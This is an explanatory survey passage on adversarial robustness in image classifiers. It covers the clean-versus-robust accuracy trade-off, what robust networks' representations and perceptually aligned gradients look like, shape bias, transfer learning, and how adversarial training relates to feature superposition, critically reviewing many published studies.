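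Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use one labelled example as its weights. The signal adds up across the inputs while the noise mostly cancels. New examples score about 10,000 on average in favour of the right class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is almost perfect.

An l-infinity attack reduces the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes the weights large. With a budget of 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and succeeds about half the time. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of five. The attack then lowers the score by only about 2,900 and almost always fails.

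Averaging needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d to withstand a fixed perturbation budget ε in this range. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm's robust accuracy is close to 50%, the same as always giving one answer.

The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. If every input value is exactly 1 or −1, a network can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness as well as for accuracy on clean data. Images of handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

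This kind of conflict disappears with enough data, unlike the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Experiments suggest that a shortage of data causes part of the conflict in real networks. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, Schmidt and colleagues found that as the training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also identifies generalisation as the main difficulty and stresses the importance of training set size. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that additional unlabelled images ease the trade-off.

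But a shortage of data can't easily explain why adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only as Tsipras and colleagues' training sets grew. A simpler explanation is that a standard network needs many examples to make good use of the weak patterns that a robust network drops. It gains little from those patterns when data is scarce, but pulls ahead as the training set grows.

### Images that only one model gets right

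Average accuracy doesn't show that the robust model does better on some images. *Natural Jammers* compares standard and robust models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, without any attack. These are the results for ResNet-50, with the robust model trained against l2 perturbations of size up to 1.

| Which model is right | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both | 66.1% |
| Only the standard model | 10.0% |
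| Only the robust model | 4.3% |
| Neither | 19.6% |

The standard model's clean accuracy is therefore 76.1% and the robust model's is 70.4%. The paper lists the second figure under "Rob. Acc.", but it is accuracy on clean images, not under attack. Only the standard model gets 10.0% of the images right, and only the robust model gets another 4.3% right, which gives the net loss of 5.7 points. With a budget of 3, the first share rises to 16.9% and the second falls to 3.6%.

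The researchers call the 4.3% "jammed images" because they blame non-robust features for the standard model's mistakes on them. To test this, they passed the images through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. On the images that only the robust model had got right, the standard model's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both models had got right. A stronger filter lowered it from 100% to 23.7% on images that only the standard model had got right.

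In a second test, the researchers combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the broad shapes of an image that both models had classified correctly. The standard model gave the hybrid the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When the researchers split a jammed image into its components and reassembled it, the model gave the wrong label again 99.9% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the model only in combination with the image it came from.

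However, any two independently trained models will disagree on some images, even if neither is robust. If a second standard ResNet-50 made exactly the same mistakes as the first, there would be no images that only the second classified correctly. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only the second would be right on about 18% of all images. The true figure must be between these two, and it could be close to 4.3%. *Natural Jammers* does not compare two standard models, so its results can't show how much of the 4.3% is due to robustness.

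The filter test has a similar weakness. The researchers selected the jammed images from the standard model's mistakes, so its accuracy on them starts at 0% and any change to the images can only raise it. Its accuracy on the other groups starts at 100% and can only fall. If many of the mistakes were close calls, almost any small change would correct some of them. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing the images had this effect: 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the group and 873 others joined it. The researchers see this turnover as evidence that jamming is a stable property of the models and data, but chance disagreement between two models would also produce it. Filtering images that a second standard model gets right and the first gets wrong would help distinguish the two explanations.

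### Attempts to shrink the gap

Many methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by training harder on the examples where attacks still succeed. Wang and Liu question this approach in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). They measured how much attacks changed the class scores of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks changed the scores more than failed ones did in a standard network, but less in an adversarially trained network. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network already keeps its scores steady enough on the examples where attacks succeed, and that the problem is a decision boundary too close to those examples.

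Their method adds a penalty that makes the scores change at an even rate along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. Halfway along the path, for example, the scores should have changed by half the total. This discourages curvature in the direction of the attack without requiring the scores to stay constant. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 with an l-infinity budget of 8, averaged over three runs. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

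| Images | Original method | Clean accuracy, before and after | AutoAttack accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 82.9%, 83.2% | 46.7%, 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.9%, 75.4% | 46.7%, 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 56.6%, 58.2% | 25.0%, 24.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training | 46.3%, 47.7% | 17.1%, 17.8% |

Most of the gains are small, and with MART the penalty lowered clean accuracy. Wang and Liu combined the penalty with a stronger existing method in a wide network on CIFAR-10 and reached 86.8% clean and 55.0% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 54.8% for the existing method alone. Standard wide networks reach about 95% clean accuracy, so most of the gap remains.

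*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports much higher clean accuracy. Its method varies the perturbation budget at random during training and includes clean images, which have a budget of zero. A wide network trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 94.2% clean accuracy, less than two points below the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for the standard version. Its accuracy under attack was 82.6% at a budget of 2, 69.4% at 4 and 48.3% at 8. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at a budget of 8 to 46.6%. This network's clean accuracy was over seven points higher than that of Wang and Liu's network, and its accuracy at the largest budget was lower by almost as much, if the attacks were equally strong.

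## What do a robust model's internal representations look like?

A deep classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation, the last layer before the scores. In a standard network, two pictures can have nearly the same representation but show different things, so the representation doesn't reliably record what a picture shows. Engstrom and colleagues demonstrated this by taking two unrelated photographs and adjusting the pixels of the first until its representation nearly matched that of the second. The result still looked like the first photograph, but the network gave it nearly the same class scores as the second.

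The study compared standard and robust ResNet-50s on Restricted ImageNet and repeated the main experiments on the full ImageNet. The robust networks were trained with an l2 budget of 3, enough to change every pixel value by about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly over the image. As usual, the robust network was less accurate on clean images, scoring 57.9% on ImageNet compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

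### Recovering an image from its representation

The inversion experiment uses the same search that exposed the problem in standard networks. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training images in this way too. If R(x) is the representation of an image x, x₁ the source image and x₂ the target, the search looks for the change δ that will

**minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖**

The search ran for 10,000 steps, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The result usually looked like the source with the standard network, but with the robust network it looked like the target, though not an exact copy, and this resemblance to the target held for different source images and for random noise.

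This might only restate the network's robustness, since a small change to the source can't move a robust representation very far. To check, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the source. A small change brought the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's came close only when the permitted change was many times the training budget. Even under tight limits, when the match was poor, the altered images began to show recognisable parts of the target.

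Inversion also worked for photographs from classes missing from the training set and for random kaleidoscope patterns. A network trained to sort animals into nine groups had therefore kept much more information about an image than it needed for that task.

Earlier methods had also recovered images from standard representations, so these results don't mean that those representations lack the information. But the earlier methods needed a second trained network or built-in assumptions about what natural images look like, and the robust networks needed neither. The comparison also rests mainly on how the images look, and failing to find a deceptive image doesn't prove that none exists.

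Inversion can blend two images through their representations. Engstrom and colleagues averaged the representations of two photographs in varying proportions and searched for an image whose representation matched each average. The robust network produced plausible intermediate pictures. The standard network's results looked much like the double exposure produced by averaging the pixels directly, with both objects faintly visible.

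### What single components respond to

Researchers can find out what each component of a representation responds to by changing an image until that component is as large as possible. In a standard network, this is easy but rarely informative, because the image either barely changes or fills with abstract patterns.

Researchers usually improve such pictures by shifting the image at random during the search, or by restricting the search to natural-looking images. It is then hard to know how much of the picture comes from the network rather than the restriction. Engstrom and colleagues needed neither technique for the robust network. Each component they displayed produced the same recognisable pattern from several starting images, and the test photographs that activated the component most strongly also contained it. By stopping the search early, they could add one feature, such as stripes or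 red limbs, to a photograph and leave the rest recognisable.

### Why the gradients look like objects

All these searches follow gradients with respect to the pixels, so their results depend on those gradients. A standard network's gradient looks like noise when displayed as a picture, while a robust network's tends to trace the object. Tsipras and colleagues noticed this in 2018, and researchers now call gradients like the robust network's perceptually aligned.

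Methods other than adversarial training can also produce perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them even in networks adversarially trained with perturbation budgets so small that the networks gained little robustness and lost little accuracy.

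The penalty on slope explains why a network stops using most of the faint patterns whose slopes add up to something like noise, but it doesn't explain why the remainder looks like an object.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric answer. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a common assumption is that they lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, the data manifold. At any image, the gradient splits into a part along this surface, which points towards other natural images, and a part at right angles to it, which points towards images that never occur. For very small random noise, they proved that

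**share of the output's response due to off-manifold noise = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²**

where the response is the average squared change in the output, g is the gradient and g_off is its off-manifold part. Suppose the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part length 4. The share is then 16/25, or 64%, and most of the gradient looks like nothing in nature. If training shortens the off-manifold part to 1, the share falls to 10%.

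Ordinary robust training penalises both parts of the gradient equally, but it can shorten the off-manifold part without losing accuracy, because there are no training images in those directions. Shortening the on-manifold part flattens the function along the manifold, which makes real images of different classes harder to tell apart. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument, not a proof.

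They tested it with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) to estimate the directions of the manifold. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks' response to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while the response to on-manifold noise hardly changed at first. Past a certain point, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths. Gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training all produced this pattern.

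### What separates the explanations

Other explanations of aligned gradients make similar predictions. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore changes that people ignore will come to use features like those people use. A second proposal is that a classifier implicitly learns which images are probable, so its gradient points towards more typical members of a class. A third is that the gradient lies on the data manifold. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* instead examines the layers themselves, where fewer overlapping features might make each one easier to interpret.

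Srinivas and colleagues treat backgrounds differently from the second and third accounts. Suppose a network classifies birds photographed against scenery unrelated to the species. A photograph with different scenery would still look natural, so the data manifold includes such changes. A model of probable images would have to cover them, but the best possible classifier would ignore them. Srinivas and colleagues proved that this classifier's gradient lies on what they call the signal manifold, which includes only the parts of the image that carry information about the class.

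To test this, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits and put noise on either the letter or the digit. A standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This favours the signal account, at least for simple images. When there are many varied classes, the background often predicts the label, and then the accounts agree.

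Their other main result can't distinguish between the accounts. They had no perfect classifier to compare with, so they scored each gradient by its similarity to the output of a diffusion model, which gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A network that had implicitly learned which images are probable would score well too.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) limits how much any manifold account can explain. It compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the whole region of inputs that a network treats as one class. In standard networks the two sets overlapped no more than chance would produce, and in the most robust networks only slightly more. This is compatible with the findings of Srinivas and colleagues, because they measured slopes at real images and most of each class's region lies far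 from any real image.

### What a legible gradient proves

If a gradient traces a ship's hull, the network's output near that image depends more on the hull than on scattered noise. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this when it uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer.

But the gradient doesn't show how the network combines what it detects, or whether it has learned the right rule. For example, a network that recognised ships by the water around them could have a gradient that clearly traced the waves.

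*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can take arbitrary forms while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding the same function of the image, h(x), to every class score changes each score's gradient by the gradient of h. The class probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores.

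*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that adversarial training prevents arbitrary changes to the gradients, because the attack used in training depends on them. But it can't prevent the network from adding the same function of the input to every class score, which changes each score's gradient but leaves the loss the same at every input, attacked or not. The gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two scores, is therefore safer to interpret than the gradient of a single score.

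Legibility is some evidence of robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them considerably more robust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, ranked 38 vision and vision-language models by robustness without attacking them. They used only a few images to measure how well the edges in each model's gradient matched the edges in the image. Within groups of comparable models, this method put about 84% of pairs in the same order as attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's values made the rankings much worse, so the spatial pattern matters. Wang and colleagues leave open why the match should indicate robustness in general.

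Interpretable gradients can also help an attacker. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition models trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and linked this structure to greater success in reconstructing private faces.

### Shape and texture

If robust networks respond to objects' outlines, they might also rely more on shape and less on texture. In the usual test, a network classifies images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People have a shape bias of 0.96.

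Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured this for 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The table gives results for some of the adversarially trained models. The third column is accuracy on images without fine detail, divided by accuracy on clean images.

| Training budget (l2) | Shape bias | Relative accuracy without fine detail | ImageNet accuracy |
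|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 70.4% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 56.1% |

Shape bias rose steadily with the budget, but a high shape bias doesn't make a network robust. A ResNet-50 trained only on images with scrambled textures had a shape bias of 0.81, higher than any of the adversarially trained networks. Under a very weak attack, with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 18.4% for an ordinary network.

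The test may be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't agree on which texture one of the test's images contained. The score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

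The replacement test uses 6,000 images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and it scores shape and texture separately by how highly the network ranks the correct class. On the older test, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s preferred shape significantly more than an ordinary network did. On the replacement test, the difference was not significant, and adversarial training didn't increase the networks' use of either cue.

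That undermines the claim that adversarial training teaches networks to see shapes, but doesn't settle it. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to have no effect on the preference and count the null result as a sign that their test works, so treating it as strong independent evidence would be circular. They also pooled networks trained with very different budgets, which could hide a trend like the one in the table. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes even the starting assumption that ordinary networks prefer texture. On Kim and colleagues' test, an ordinary ResNet-50 showed almost no preference for either cue.

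### Transfer to new tasks

Representations that describe images well should be useful for more than the task the network was trained on. Transfer learning tests this by adapting a network trained on one dataset to a second dataset. In 2020, practitioners usually started with an ImageNet classifier, and the usual advice was to pick the most accurate one.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and robust networks on 12 image collections. They adapted each network either by freezing it and training only a new linear classifier on its representations (fixed-feature) or by retraining all the weights (full). Neither method used adversarial training on the new task. The table shows clean accuracy on six of the collections and my average over all 12.

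| Images | Fixed, standard | Fixed, robust | Full, standard | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

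The robust networks clearly outperformed the standard ones with frozen features, although the two CIFAR collections account for over half of the average gain. When all the weights were retrained, the gain was less than one point, and the standard network scored higher on the flowers and pets collections, though not by a statistically significant margin. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

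Salman and colleagues gave the robust networks one advantage in this comparison by choosing the best training budget for each collection. They chose it using separate training runs, so luck doesn't explain the gains, but anyone using the method would have to repeat the search. The best l2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly a tenth of that for most of the others.

Image size probably explains much of this variation. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, and enlarging it to ImageNet's 224 turns each pixel into a block of 49. If two CIFAR images are 0.5 apart in l2 distance, the enlarged versions are about 3.5 apart, so a network trained to ignore changes of up to 3 can still detect the difference. In a large photograph of an aircraft, the detail that identifies the aircraft's model may change the image by less than 3. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all the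 collections to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best budgets became similar to those for CIFAR.

A network with lower ImageNet accuracy can transfer better if it is more robust, because accuracy and robustness each help separately. In one architecture, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after full retraining from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks trained with that same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, as is usually expected. Comparing standard and robust networks by ImageNet accuracy alone misses the benefit of robustness.

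Salman and colleagues did not establish why robust features transfer well. A preference for shape is probably not the reason, since networks trained on images with scrambled textures transferred worse than robust networks on every dataset Salman and colleagues compared. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made for robust networks fool other networks more often than those made for standard networks, and suggests that adversarial training moves networks towards meaningful features that different models share.

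### Tests on newer models

Many practitioners now start from models trained on much larger collections, such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, or DINO, which learns from images without labels. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 40 pretrained networks, five of which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, on six tasks with little training data. Those five did best when computing power allowed only brief retraining or a new final layer. With longer retraining, networks trained in the ordinary way on large labelled collections often did best, and adversarial pretraining helped larger networks less.

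This resembles the 2020 result, in which the robust networks' advantage was also largest when most weights stayed fixed. It isn't a replication, because here the retraining was itself adversarial and the scores combined accuracy on clean, attacked and corrupted images.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well models predict which of two images people would judge more similar to a third. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models did better than the originals, with gains of 3–7%, and DINO models improved too. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' view that robust representations are closer to human perception, at least for judging similarity. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation across six vision transformers between how well people could understand a model's features and how well the model performed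 on other tasks.

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), which used one CLIP model to make another robust, reports the less favourable result. When the first model had been adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, the second did better on Tiny-ImageNet but much worse on several other datasets, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Salman and colleagues' networks were trained only on ImageNet, so they had no broader knowledge to lose in adversarial training. A CLIP model starts with much broader knowledge and can lose much of it when it adapts to a small dataset.

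## Does adversarial training make a layer hold fewer features?

Robust networks may be easier to interpret because their layers hold fewer features. A layer of 512 numbers can represent more than 512 features if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular pattern across those numbers, and the directions overlap. This is called superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates the others, and some researchers think adversarial attacks exploit this. If they are right, adversarial training should make a layer hold fewer features, or at least make them overlap less.

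### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n features. A matrix W compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

**h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)**

Training makes x′ as close as possible to x, measured by squared error. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature.

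The number of features the network stores depends on their sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

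An opposite pair stores two features in a single number, with positive values for one feature and negative values for the other. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the network recovers each feature correctly unless both are present and cancel out. If each is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in 1% of inputs. Without the ReLU, the network would make an error whenever either feature appeared, and storing more features than it has dimensions would never help.

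### How small nudges add up

Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and is stored in the direction vᵢ, which has length 1. A later layer measures feature j by how far the representation points along vⱼ:

**measured strength of j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i**

The sum is the interference. For example, if about 100 features are spread as evenly as possible over 50 dimensions, each pair overlaps by about 0.1, positively or negatively. If one other feature is present at strength 1, it adds at most 0.1 to feature j, and a bias of −0.1 followed by a ReLU removes the error.

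An attacker can instead nudge all the other features at once. Raising each feature that overlaps positively with feature j by 0.05, and lowering each that overlaps negatively by the same amount, adds 0.005 per feature, so a hundred nudges add 0.5. After the bias, feature j has a measured strength of 0.4 even though it is absent.

The measured strength is a weighted sum with about the same weights as the linear classifier in the first chapter. Overlap between features therefore multiplies the largest possible change in this sum by 11 under an l-infinity budget, but only by √2 under an l2 budget. When features are spread evenly, the square of the l2 factor equals the number of features per dimension, which is about 2 here.

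Elhage and colleagues tested their networks with l2 attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the attacks from the weights W, because most of the ReLUs output zero on sparse inputs, which masked the gradients. They were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

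### Adversarial training in the toy network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

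Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks at the same sparsity levels, giving equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and on inputs attacked with a budget of 10% of their length. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about half as much in the robust network as in the standard one. Attacks on the standard network activated many overlapping features together, while attacks on the robust one activated about as few as clean inputs did. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required attacks of 80% of the input's length.

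The amount of superposition doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Networks that stored their features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than the trend predicted, and so were many adversarially trained networks. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters too.

Their measure also can't establish whether the robust networks held fewer features. It adds up the squared lengths of all the feature directions and divides by the number of dimensions. A fully stored feature has a length of about 1 and an ignored one has a length of 0, so the result is roughly the number of stored features per dimension. But if training shortened every direction by 30%, the measure and the overlaps would both fall by about half without the network dropping any features.

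### Evidence from an image network

The features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a layer's activations from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues released, one standard and the others adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per activation (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

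Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer overlapping features is easier to rebuild. They could think of no other explanation, but the error can also fall because a layer holds fewer features. If a layer with 512 dimensions went from 400 features to 200, all at right angles to each other, there would be no superposition before or after, but the activations would be easier to rebuild because they contained less. Robust networks do discard predictive information, so this is a realistic possibility. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before the comparison, which corrects for differences in size but not in content. They call the network a ResNet-18, but the layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

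They also counted how many dictionary directions an attack activated. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD result is ambiguous, since an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might need more directions to represent any unusual input.

A more general reason for caution is that sparse autoencoders, like several other interpretability methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). Comparing standard and robust networks is less exposed to this problem than explaining a single network, but it still depends on the autoencoder finding features that the networks use.

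A different measure based on sparse autoencoders gives a more mixed answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each dictionary direction's share of the total activity, p, and defined

**effective features = e^H, where H = −Σ p log p**

Four directions with equal shares of the activity count as four effective features. If one direction has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

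Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features while making a network more robust. The number rose when the task was easy for the network's size and fell when the task was hard or the network was small. The pattern held for simple networks and a ResNet-18, on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues conclude that superposition can't be the general cause of vulnerability.

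The two sets of results are compatible. Gorton and Lewis studied 100 features in 20 dimensions and a network trained on ImageNet, and in both cases the network probably had limited capacity. The entropy measure is also ambiguous, because its count rises if a network uses the same features more evenly. Still, these results don't support a rule that adversarial training always reduces the number of features in a layer.

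### Is overlap enough to make a network vulnerable?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the reverse effect, of superposition on vulnerability. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the task has an exact rule, they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

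If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the original and target classes, the best l2 attack is proportional to

**Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)**

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with this difference, including classes unrelated to either answer. Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks given by the formula with those PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0 for random directions.

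This close match is weak evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. The network is linear, so the formula gives the best attack whether or not the features overlap, and PGD should find that attack either way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The test without superposition is better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed which class had the most evidence, so the new answer was correct. The table shows robust accuracy as Stevinson and colleagues added more classes.

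| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Extra classes make the task harder even without overlap, as the results for two and five classes show in the column for one class per dimension. But that effect is small. Robust accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions.

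Superposition may also help explain why the same adversarial example can fool several networks. An attack tuned to one arrangement of features should work on any network with the same arrangement, even if the whole arrangement is rotated. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the inputs were correlated, because features that often occur together tend to end up in directions that interfere less. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

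Results on photographs give less support to the idea that superposition is the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and trained it on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted well which other class scores an attack would raise or lower (correlation 0.89). For example, one attack that changed the network's classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

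Yet widening the layer hardly made the network more robust. Under an l-infinity budget of 2, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Robust accuracy fell from about 20% to 15% as a share of the images the network got right without an attack. Overlap between the class directions shaped the attacks but wasn't the reason they succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, since the experiment didn't control it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

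### Which features the network drops

On this account, a feature can be fragile because of how the network stores it. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the fragility to patterns in the data that are too faint to survive a perturbation. Adam Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* combines the two ideas, proposing that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features and that superposition then falls because the network has fewer features to store.

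Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped only if its direction was shorter than 0.01, so directions that got shorter without disappearing were not counted. In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 to make them robust, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90.

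The weak features are fragile. At a sparsity of 0.90, a typical input contains about three strong features with values near 5.7 and seven weak ones near 0.19. The attack can change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length, or about 0.9. A change of only 0.5 erases all seven weak features, while the largest allowed change, applied to one strong feature, reduces it by about a sixth.

But the weak features also have little effect on the training loss. The loss is the squared error, so ignoring a strong feature adds 900 times as much loss as ignoring a weak one. All 70 weak features together account for about 0.3% of the total squared signal. Adversarial training might therefore have dropped them because they reduced the loss too little to justify even a small risk, and it might have kept equally fragile features that reduced the loss more.

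The ordinary networks provide a partial control. They kept all 70 weak features at two sparsity levels, so low value alone wasn't enough to make training drop them. However, the threshold of 0.01 is low compared with the length of a fully stored feature, which is about 1, so some of the "kept" features may have been barely stored. A cleaner test would multiply the error on each weak feature by 900, making all the features equally valuable while leaving the weak ones just as easy to erase. Elhage and colleagues' model already includes such importance weights.

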